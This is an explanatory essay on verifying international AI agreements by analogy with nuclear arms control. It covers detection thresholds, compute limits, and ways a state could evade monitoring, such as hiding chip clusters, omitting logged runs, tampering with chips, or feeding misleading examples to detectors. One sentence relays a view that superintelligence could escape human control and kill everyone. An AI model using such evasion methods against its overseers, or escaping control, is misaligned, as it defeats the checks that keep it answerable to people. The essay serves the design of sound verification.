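# Threat Models and Soundness Standards for Verification Between Rival States

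## What verification between rival states involves

In arms control, verification means finding out whether another country is keeping its side of an agreement. It developed between the United States and the Soviet Union, which each wanted limits on the other's nuclear weapons and would not take the other's word that the limits held. At first the two governments watched from a distance with satellites, radar and electronic surveillance, which arms controllers call national technical means. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles later opened sites in both countries to inspectors, and START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, let them arrive at short notice and check a deployed missile for extra warheads. New START took effect in February 2011. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) reports that in the treaty's first eleven months, American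 teams carried out 16 inspections in Russia, Russian teams carried out 17 in the United States, and the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications.

Even that much access leaves some doubt about compliance. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, says that no treaty is "100% verifiable". The United States has settled for confidence that it would detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, a standard known as effective verification.

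Researchers now want to extend verification to artificial intelligence, for the same reason it was used for missiles. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own advanced AI if they cannot trust other states to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them behind.

### The parties and their possible mistakes

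The *prover* is the party that must show it is keeping the agreement, and the *verifier* is the party that checks. When American inspectors counted warheads at a Russian missile base, Russia was the prover and the United States was the verifier. Under other treaties, the verifier is an international inspectorate. The prover includes the companies, engineers and record-keepers a state can direct, as well as its defence ministry. Under a two-way treaty, each state is both prover and verifier, so each must accept the same inspections it demands.

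*Declared activity* is whatever the prover reports to the verifier, such as the missile bases that Russia listed in the treaty's database. *Undeclared activity* is whatever the prover keeps hidden, such as a missile in a warehouse that appears on no list. Inspectors can check a declaration by comparing it with what they find at the listed sites, but to find the hidden missile they would have to search the country. Baker and colleagues apply the same division to AI, where a verifier has to establish both that the declared uses of large computing facilities follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. A verifier that checked only the declared uses could certify every listed data centre and still miss a violation at an unlisted one.

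At the end of all this the verifier either passes the prover or flags it, and it can go wrong in two ways.

| | The prover complied | The prover broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier passes it | Correct | False accept |
| The verifier flags it | False alarm | Correct |

A *false accept* is a missed violation, as when inspectors approve a base where one missile carries an extra warhead. A *false alarm* is a report of a violation that did not occur, as when an analyst mistakes a permitted missile in a photograph for a banned one.

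Two properties keep these mistakes in check. A system has *soundness* if a violator passes with at most a stated small probability, whatever it does within the threat model. For example, a warhead inspection would be sound at the 5% level if no trick available to Russia gave it more than a 5% chance of hiding its extra warheads. The *threat model* is a written statement of what the cheater wants, knows, can spend and can control, and of what the designers assume to lie beyond its reach. A system has *completeness* if a compliant prover passes with at least a stated high probability, so that an honest Russia would get a clean report from, say, 99 inspections in 100. In symbols:

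- Soundness: P(pass | violation) ≤ β, for every way of cheating that the threat model allows.
- Completeness: P(pass | compliance) ≥ 1 − α.

Here β is a ceiling on the false-accept rate and α is a ceiling on the false-alarm rate. Cryptographers have stricter formal versions of both. Achieving both properties at once is difficult, but achieving either alone is trivial, since a verifier can avoid missing violations by flagging everybody or avoid false alarms by passing everybody.

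An invented example shows how the false-accept rate depends on the threat model. Suppose a country has put extra warheads on five of its 100 missiles, and inspectors open ten missiles chosen at random. The chance that none of the ten has extra warheads is about 58%. That is the false-accept rate for this violation, and the *detection probability*, the chance that the inspectors catch it, is the remaining 42%. Now suppose someone on the inspection team tells the host a day early which ten missiles the team will open. The host moves the extra warheads elsewhere, and the false-accept rate rises to 100%. The sampling arithmetic is correct, but the designers wrongly assumed that the host could not learn the choice in advance.

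### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

People often use "verification" to cover three activities that are better kept separate. Monitoring is collecting data, verification itself is judging whether a state has complied, and enforcement is whatever a state does about a violation. The Congressional Research Service divides the process into five parts: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution.

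Treaty language has to come first, because a verifier needs to know what would count as a violation. The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each, but the negotiators never agreed on which warheads to count, so each government declared whatever number it chose. Neither side could violate the limit before 31 December 2012, the only day it applied. Monitoring under the older START treaty continued for much of the period before that date and provided plenty of information about Russian forces, but it could not settle which warheads counted toward the Moscow Treaty's limit.

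Monitoring then collects data from satellites and other systems outside the country, or from inspectors and sensors inside it. Analysts sort the data, compare sources and try to resolve ambiguities, though some usually remain.

Evaluation means deciding whether the other side has complied, and the Congressional Research Service treats it as mainly a political act. Political leaders have to judge whether an unclear activity is significant and whether they can accept the risk. They make a similar judgement earlier, when they decide how much inspection to ask for. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. The number mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each figure was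 a government's view of how much uncertainty it could tolerate, not a seismologist's estimate. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

The soundness of a whole verification system depends on the people at the evaluation stage as well as on the instruments, because both affect the false-accept rate. If ministers will not call anything a violation without a photograph, a cheater who avoids being photographed will pass, however suspicious the rest of the record looks.

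Resolution, or enforcement, is how a state responds to a suspected violation. It can raise its concern through diplomatic channels or in a commission set up by the treaty for this purpose. If the violation continues, the state can change its own forces to offset the other side's gain or, in the extreme, leave the treaty. Detection does not guarantee any of these responses. During the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts expected that the United States would detect Soviet violations and then do nothing because it lacked either the military means or the political will, and some opposed the treaties for that reason.

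### The AI terms

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called *model weights*, that determine its output for any input. *Training* sets those numbers by running the model on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting them. *Inference* is the use of the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. At large scale, both require *AI chips*, specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres. The weights are a computer file that fits on a few disks, so an inspector who arrives after training has finished may find nothing unusual.

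That is one reason why proposals tend to concentrate on the computation itself, or *compute*. An agreement can set a *compute threshold*, a number of operations above which a training run falls under its rules. For a sense of scale, ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Reaching a high threshold takes a lot of hardware and time, and Daley points out that data centres and their power sources are visible physical infrastructure. Once a verifier has identified a site, an agreement can require the operator to hand over *data centre logs*, the records of how it has used its chips.

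Logs are easy to forge, so the proposals add two further tools. A *commitment* is a short cryptographic fingerprint of some data. The prover hands over the fingerprint now and keeps the data secret; if it later produces altered data, the fingerprint will not match. *Recomputation* means rerunning a sample of the declared work to check that it gives the recorded outputs. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how commitments could let a verifier test secret data. The prover runs its computations on hardware that produces commitments the verifier can trust. It later brings the underlying data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Comparing the data with the commitments there reveals any substitution, and the verifier's tests run without exposing the data to the verifier's staff. The verifier may also need to keep the details of its tests secret, because a prover that knew them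 could prepare computations that pass the tests but defeat their purpose.

### A running example

Daley offers a thought experiment in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips. They prohibit undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size, but both remain free to train models as large as they like. The agreement gives each side warning of the other's large runs, which is a weaker bargain than a cap on capability and perhaps an easier one to reach. Daley leaves out other countries, although a real agreement would need the cooperation of every state that hosts large numbers of the relevant chips.

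In this example, China is the prover; the roles reverse for American runs. National law in each country requires AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which nobody can alter without leaving a trace. China declares each large run before it starts. To be useful, the declaration would have to give at least the site, the chips, the dates and the planned amount of computation.

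The verifier sees little of the run itself. A technical secretariat that the two governments control jointly receives narrowly specified reports of chip use and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the secretariat finds a discrepancy, it can request managed access, a visit on terms that limit what the visitors can learn, because an inspection could also serve espionage. The two governments agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences are.

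A verifier might use the tools above to check a declared run as follows. During the run, the prover commits to snapshots of the weights and to the data and code in use. Afterwards, the verifier picks a few stretches of the run at random. Staff in the neutral data centre confirm that the prover's files match the commitments. They then repeat the training steps in each stretch, starting from its opening snapshot, and check whether they arrive at its closing one. The verifier also adds up all the declared work and compares it with what the site's chips could have done in that time, using power meters, for instance. If a large amount of capacity is unexplained, the verifier has reason to ask questions. These checks cover only sites the verifier knows about, so a hidden data centre would require other methods, such as intelligence work or whistleblowers.

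Cheating, in this example, means secretly training a model above the threshold. The cheater gains time because its rival does not know that a more powerful model is coming and does not prepare. Nobody yet knows how much that time is worth. If a lead in AI is usually short, the harm from a rival's emergency response probably outweighs the benefit of concealment, and a moderately good verification system may be enough to deter cheating. If a large enough lead would bring a lasting and decisive advantage, a single successful violation would be enormously valuable. Daley notes that the leading state would then have little incentive to accept monitoring in the first place.

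Baker and colleagues count six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary national intelligence. They expect that a state could get around the first three, which are technical, until there is substantial progress in research and infrastructure. The layers that rely on people need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many accomplices a violation requires and how loyal they are. Harack is more optimistic about the near term and cites a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on one another's private data. This is evidence that organisations can check things without sharing secrets, but the participants were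 cooperating, and Harack warns that the commercial technology behind such schemes was not built to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No public AI agreement between the United States and China has a verification system yet, and most of what the two governments have announced is too vague to verify. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen on 19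 November, President Trump said that both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI, but added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how this would work. These pledges have the Moscow Treaty's problem more severely, because they don't even include a number. The detailed work is happening outside government. In July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked Washington to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI, according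 to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published a paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, on turning shared goals into claims that each country could check through oversight, technical proof or the computing infrastructure itself. They say the available mechanisms vary in maturity and call for more research and testing before the two countries can settle on practical arrangements.

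## Deciding which violations must be caught, and how soon

The hypothetical inspection of ten missiles had a 42% chance of catching a country that had put extra warheads on five of its 100 missiles. If the country had put them on thirty, the same inspection would catch it about 98% of the time. Calling a verification system sound therefore means little until its designer has specified which violations it must catch. Catching even the smallest violations would require inspections that cost more and intrude further than most governments accept. The designer must also set a deadline for detection, because catching a violation is of little use once the cheater has gained its advantage.

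### Adequate and effective verification

American officials based their standard on the *significant violation*, one large enough to change the other side's security. In the 1970s, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, they judged a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration thought this too weak. According to the Congressional Research Service, its officials believed that the Soviet Union might break treaty terms even where cheating brought no military gain, and that the United States would suffer politically for letting it happen. Their replacement in the 1980s, "effective verification", also covered lesser violations that might call for a political response, which could include moving a missile without the required notice.

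In practice the two standards were much the same. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, defended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the Senate in 1988. He had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without a real chance that the United States would notice. The United States needed to notice in time to respond and deny Moscow the benefit of cheating. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported that Nitze, testifying on 28 January, conceded that some missiles might stay hidden in the Soviet Union's vast territory. He said that a secret force large enough to matter would involve great cost and risk. Without flight tests, it would also become less reliable, and the Soviets would begin to doubt their own missiles.

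Senator Jesse Helms was not persuaded and cited military intelligence figures suggesting that Moscow could have up to 300 more missiles than the 650 it had declared. Nitze replied that the declaration was, on the whole, within the range of American estimates. Three hundred missiles would have been almost half the declared force, so Nitze's case also depended on what the Soviet Union could do with missiles it had to hide. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* likewise argues that Soviet forces could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States detecting it. Only inspections anywhere and at any time offered any hope of finding every missile, and Washington did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right in America.

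People who accept the standard can still disagree about which violations meet it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, citing the new SS-25 missile as an example. By 2002 relations had changed so much that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld saw no military significance even in a Russian breach of the Moscow Treaty's main limit, since the United States no longer sized its forces against Russia's. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) returned to something close to the 1970s wording, under which a party should be able to detect a militarily significant violation before it endangers security. None of these formulas contains a number, which leaves open a question posed by SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm: "what scale of evasion would be militarily significant?"

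### How the IAEA put numbers on the words

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world, had to decide which violations it must catch, and how soon, to plan its work. Its 1972 model agreement for states without nuclear weapons sets the aim of inspection as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but defines neither "timely" nor "significant". Diversion means taking declared material out of peaceful use. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), a group of technical advisers worked on the problem for several years and gave the agency a set of figures in 1977.

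A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of material with which the agency cannot rule out a state making one nuclear explosive. The figure allows for material lost in processing (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022). *Conversion time* is how long the state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The agency assumes that the state has already built its workshops, tested its methods and made all the non-nuclear parts. It leaves out the time needed to move the material to the workshop and assemble the bomb. The *timeliness goal* is the longest delay the agency aims to allow between a diversion and its detection.

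| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

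Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235. The goals are longer for materials lower in the table because the state has more work to do with them. For example, it must chemically extract plutonium from used fuel before it can shape any metal.

A state might take 8 kg of plutonium all at once or in small amounts over an accounting period. The IAEA looks for sudden removal with checks during the year, and for gradual removal by comparing what entered the plant with what left and what remains. The three timeliness goals come from the glossary in force when Cochran wrote. The agency could relax them for a state in which it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. It now tailors its targets to each state after studying how that state could acquire one significant quantity.

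### Cochran's objections

Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA's quantities were about eight times too high. Dividing them by eight gives 1 kg of plutonium or about 3 kg of highly enriched uranium. His organisation estimated that a state with advanced bomb-making skills would need about that much for a small explosion, equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT. It estimated that a state with low technical skill would need 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of highly enriched uranium for an explosion of 20,000 tonnes. Compared with those amounts, the IAEA's figures are only about a third to a half too high, before any allowance for losses. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which cheater and which bomb the agency should plan for, and Cochran's case is stronger if the threat model includes skilled states and small bombs.

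The objection about time is harder to answer. Cochran accepts the estimate that a state needs seven to ten days to turn metal into bomb parts, citing the Hiroshima bomb. By 14 July 1945 the Oak Ridge plant had produced barely enough uranium for the weapon, and the last finished parts left New Mexico by air on 26 July. Allowing for shipping and losses, Cochran infers that Los Alamos made those last parts in nine days or less. A state that diverted metal the day after a monthly inspection could therefore have its bomb parts about three weeks before the inspectors came back.

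The advisers proposed the figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them as guidelines, not requirements. The agency also has to avoid undue interference in the running of civil plants, which limits how often inspectors can visit. It says that absolute assurance is impossible and that it aims to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. These are fair reasons for accepting a weaker goal, but the three-week gap remains. Cochran adds that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied, because the agency was short of money and member states resisted.

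Cochran considers even detection within ten days too slow, because the agency's staff could not write a report and get it through their own board to the UN Security Council in that time. He proposes that states without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal or unused compounds, and should not have enrichment plants or reprocess used fuel, even on a small scale. Inspectors would then look for a forbidden plant or stockpile, which would exist months or years before a bomb. These limits would rule out part of the civil nuclear industry in those states, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy.

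### What would be the AI counterpart of 8 kg of plutonium?

AI has no agreed equivalent. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looked for AI versions of 24 of the IAEA's tools and noted that formal standards for verifying AI development do not yet exist.

Capability would be the most direct measure, because it is what a rival fears. But nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and testing the finished model would catch a violation only after it was complete. Chip-hours are easy to compare with an inventory of chips, but a new chip performs more operations in an hour than an old one. Counting operations avoids that problem, although the agreement then needs a rule for counting operations at different precisions, since chips run faster when they use less precise arithmetic.

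Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, chose operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building AI far better than people at all mental tasks until it can be done safely. Their draft sets these lines:

- Above 10²² operations, a training run needs approval and monitoring.
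- Above 10²³ operations, further training of an existing model is illegal.
- Above 10²⁴ operations, any training run is illegal.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, must be in a declared and monitored site.

The limit for existing models is ten times lower because the cheater starts with most of the work already done. Uranium enrichment is similar. Cochran calculates that a state starting from reactor fuel instead of natural uranium could cut the enrichment work for one significant quantity by more than 80%.

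The MIRI draft is much stricter than the running example, in which the United States and China may train models of any size if they declare them. Its ban starts slightly below the compute used to train some leading models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Still, 10²⁴ operations can serve as the threshold above which China must declare a run.

Counting training operations leaves out inference. The draft concentrates on training partly because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were clearly capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves. Once models can do that, a state could commit a significant violation by setting a permitted model to work on forbidden research, without training anything above the threshold. Scher and colleagues expect this to be much harder to verify.

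### How fast a hidden cluster reaches the threshold

Suppose China assembles a secret cluster and starts an undeclared run. With the IAEA's assumption of a well-prepared cheater, the data and code are ready and the chips are connected, so the counterpart of conversion time is the length of the run:

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its top speed in a low-precision format, or about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, sixteen chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The same arithmetic gives the other times below. The last column shows their rough judgement of how hard it is to find a data centre of each size.

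| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |

Real runs would take somewhat longer, because large clusters lose efficiency and chips fail. A cluster that a government is hiding would also be harder to find than an ordinary data centre of the same size.

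The hardest case is 1,000 chips, in the middle of the table, because they might escape notice and would finish in 12 days. Intelligence agencies have a good chance of spotting 10,000 chips before anyone switches them on, and a verifier has two years to find 16 chips before they finish. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16, 1,000 chips would cost some $31 million, which is very little for a state.

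The deadline for detection also depends on how long the other side needs to respond and on how soon the finished model gives the cheater an advantage. Counting from the start of the run:

latest useful detection = training time + time from finished model to advantage − response time

Say Washington needs 30 days to confirm a report, consult Beijing and act. If the model is dangerous as soon as it is finished, Washington has to find the thousand-chip cluster at least 18 days before the training run begins. If China would need another 60 days to turn the model into an advantage, Washington has until 42 days after the run begins. Nitze could count on flight tests and crew training to expose a hidden missile force, but a finished model needs neither. Its developers can test it on the chips that trained it, so whoever verifies an AI agreement should not count on much extra time.

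For a cluster of this size, the verifier has to look for the chips rather than wait for signs of the run. The MIRI draft follows the same logic as Cochran's remedy and bans the undeclared cluster itself, whatever it is computing. Inventories alone would be too slow to enforce this ban. Governments would update their chip registers every 90 days under the draft, and in that time a thousand missing H100s could perform almost eight times the banned number of operations. The draft therefore also requires continuous monitoring at declared sites and 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips.

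### A threshold that shrinks

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so 10²⁴ operations will produce a more capable model in ten years than they do now, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will make much the same bomb. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take about 3 × 10²³ in a year and 10²² in a little over four years. After one year, the thousand-chip cluster would need four days instead of 12 to train a model with that capability. After four years, a set of 16 chips, small enough to escape monitoring, could train one in about a week.

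The estimate is an average of past progress, which has sometimes come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by about a factor of seven on its own. After another jump like that, a verifier's threshold could be out of date before anyone had proposed a new one.

Negotiators could lower the threshold as methods improve. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can do so immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Lower thresholds also cover more small clusters, which are the hardest to find, and eventually ordinary consumer computers. For that reason, the draft also bans research into more efficient training. That ban is difficult to check because a new algorithm has no weight or power consumption to measure. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and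 intelligence work. This is easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

### When no response would be in time

Adequate and effective verification both assume that the injured side can make up the loss. If Moscow had hidden a hundred missiles, Washington could have built more of its own. Similarly, a state that was late to detect a rival's AI lead of a few months would lose some time but could speed up its own work. But if the first state to cross some level of capability gained a lasting and decisive lead, its rival could not restore the balance afterwards, so detection would be timely only if it left enough time to stop the training run.

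Scher and colleagues take this position for a different reason. They fear that superintelligence would escape human control and kill everyone, including its builders, so they think even one success by anyone in building it would be unacceptable. They contrast this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has survived although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons.

Because the requirement is so strict, the threshold should be well below the point of danger. Nobody knows where that point is, but the authors chose 10²⁴ because they expect models trained with 2025 methods to be safe at that level. If the danger began at 10²⁶, the thousand-chip cluster would need more than three years to reach it, and even 10,000 chips would need 117 days. A verifier who caught the run as it crossed 10²⁴ would still have most of that time left. With compute requirements falling threefold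 a year, however, this hundredfold margin would be gone in a little over four years.

A government could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. Other states would know immediately, and the only question would be how long the run took. For this reason, the draft allows limits on yearly chip production, and it gathers chips in places that other states could watch and, if necessary, disable. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them would give other states far more time to respond, perhaps a decade or longer. Scher and colleagues decided against it to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement would be enough.

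## Describing how a state could cheat

The thousand-chip cluster is only one way for China to break the agreement in the running example. It could also misuse chips it has declared, tamper with the instruments that monitor them, or keep inspectors waiting outside. The verifier has to consider every method, because a state that decides to cheat will pick the one least likely to expose it. Baker and colleagues point out that this makes a system's detection probability roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations at declared sites but only 20% at hidden ones, China would build a hidden site, and the system would have about a 20% chance of catching it.

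### The parts of a threat model

Besides the cheater's goal, budget, knowledge and control, a threat model should state how much risk of exposure the cheater will accept.

In the running example, China's goal is to train a model to completion with more than 10²⁴ operations, without Washington knowing about it. A different goal, such as running thousands of extra copies of a model it already had, would need different checks.

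Cautious designers assume that the cheater has read the treaty, studied the design of every sensor and learned which tests the verifier can run. The designers then have only a few secrets to protect, such as the random choice of which parts of a training run to repeat. The inspection of ten missiles failed completely once the host knew a secret of this kind.

A state differs from a company most in how much it can control. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for hidden training in the electricity that a data centre draws. Its threat model assumes that the operator can rearrange its work to disguise the training but cannot touch the power meter. This assumption is reasonable if the operator is a company and a regulator owns the meter. In the running example, China could direct the company, the electricity utility and the police guarding the building,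 so the United States would have to help build the meter, seal it and come back to check the seal. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) proposes finding hidden clusters through their effect on the power grid, which raises the same difficulty. The paper limits its conclusion to the domestic case, in which the investigators trust the grid's measurements.

### What a state can spend

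Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a state may spend billions of dollars on AI and possibly billions more on defeating verification, and that its engineers have physical access to the chips. They want verification to make violations vastly more expensive, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long, though weaker measures can still help in combination. They warn against judging what states can do by what companies do now. A company may train its models in one large data centre because that saves money, but a state might willingly pay more to avoid detection.

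They place this opponent at the top of a five-level scale that the research organisation RAND (2024) drew up for companies trying to protect model weights from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. "OC" stands for operational capacity, and the figures are for a single operation.

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
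|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal group, or a disgruntled insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading intelligence service, on a routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

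Scher and Thiergart's cheater could outspend even OC5, and it would also have the advantage of working on its own soil, which the scale leaves out. RAND mostly considered foreign thieves who must get into somebody else's building, and it cautions that defence is much harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. A state under inspection is always at home, so it can post its own guards and take a chip apart in its own laboratory without interruption. The budgets can also understate a state's capability, because a state that has already developed its tools can reuse them for much less than they first cost. A security measure that would stop an OC5 thief may therefore fail to protect a chip that the attacker already owns.

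### How much exposure it will risk

A government may go ahead even if it expects the other side to find out. Parshall uses a rule from the mathematics of inspection, in which a rational state cheats only if

P(caught) × penalty < (1 − P(caught)) × gain

which is the same as

P(caught) < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the verifier needs a 90% chance, and even 95% is not enough once the gain is more than 19 times the penalty. Deterrence depends on how the cheater values the gain and the penalty, which the verifier has to guess.

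The rule applies when a cheater that is caught loses its whole gain. If Washington learns of the model only after China has it, China suffers the penalty but keeps the gain. It then has reason to cheat whenever the gain exceeds P(caught) × penalty. If the gain and penalty are equal, only certain detection would deter it.

### Cheating at declared sites

A prover can misreport forbidden work, for instance by declaring a training run as inference for ordinary customers. The verifier's main check is recomputation, and a second is measuring power use. During training, chips usually alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which gives the site's power draw a rhythm that inference lacks. Kimpson and colleagues detected this rhythm in simulations of a whole site, as had been done in an earlier experiment using a current probe on a single chip's power cables. Only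 one disguise often worked for short periods, and in small-scale tests it made training need much more computation. The team has not yet tried the method on measurements from a real data centre.

A prover could also write code and data specifically to fool recomputation, and Baker and colleagues list tests for such fakes among the unsolved problems. Or it could declare real work but exaggerate how much computation it required, which would leave chips free for something else. To catch that, the verifier needs a good estimate of how efficiently the site could have done the work. If the agreement includes tests of finished models, the prover might submit a weaker model than the one it uses. MIRI's *Summary* suggests running the tests in a protected part of the chip that can confirm the weights match those of the model in use, although existing chips may not be secure enough against a state.

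Commitments expose logs that the prover forges afterwards, but logs that omit runs are harder to catch. If the operator never records a run, every entry in the log can still be true and match its commitment. The verifier can then detect the run only from its total of chip time, which at a large site would need to be extremely precise. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three hours, or 0.03% of a year. Parshall reports that the best billing meters are accurate to about 0.1%, so a yearly electricity total could not reveal the missing run. The verifier would need records that account for the site's activity hour by hour.

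A cheater could also combine a little unrecorded time at a declared site with a small hidden cluster, so that neither crosses the threshold alone. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower limit for each check, perhaps half the overall threshold, to allow for this.

A state could defeat several checks at once by altering the chips or sensors. A factory might build in a *backdoor*, a hidden way around a security feature, or engineers might modify a device after installation. A designer could also hide a backdoor in the parameters of a cryptographic system. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides examine chip designs and test finished chips, which would go into enclosures that reveal tampering. Signs of alteration include a damaged seal, a circuit that differs from the approved design, or two independent sensors that disagree. Comparing a scan of a chip with its design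 is still a research problem, and both sides would also need to trust the scanner's maker.

Some detectors must be trained on examples of permitted work. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving the verifier temporary access to the prover's code so that it can label those examples correctly. But a prover that chooses what to run during that period could supply misleading examples, and the detector might learn to treat a forbidden run as normal. The verifier can rerun the examples on hardware it trusts and add some of its own. It can also check whether a site's everyday power use and network traffic stop resembling the examples once the access ends.

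### Chips outside the declared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and divided the work of policing chips into three problems:

- *Preventing escape* means making sure that chips under monitoring do not break the rules.
- *Preventing uncontrolled acquisition* means making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site.
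- *Detecting hidden capacity* means finding existing chips that nobody is monitoring.

They conclude that as violations come to need less computation, detecting hidden capacity will fail first. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a site with monitored chips. Governments can stop production of new chips because the supply chain is so narrow. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. There is no last resort for a site that nobody has found, and smaller sites are harder to find. The eight proposals nevertheless concentrate on preventing escape.

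A state could acquire hidden chips by diverting them on their way to a declared site or by leaving old ones off its declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these 4.5 million chips, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. That figure is their judgement rather than a count, but a thousand-chip cluster would need only 0.1% of it. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, and the ones it identified hold 15% of the total.

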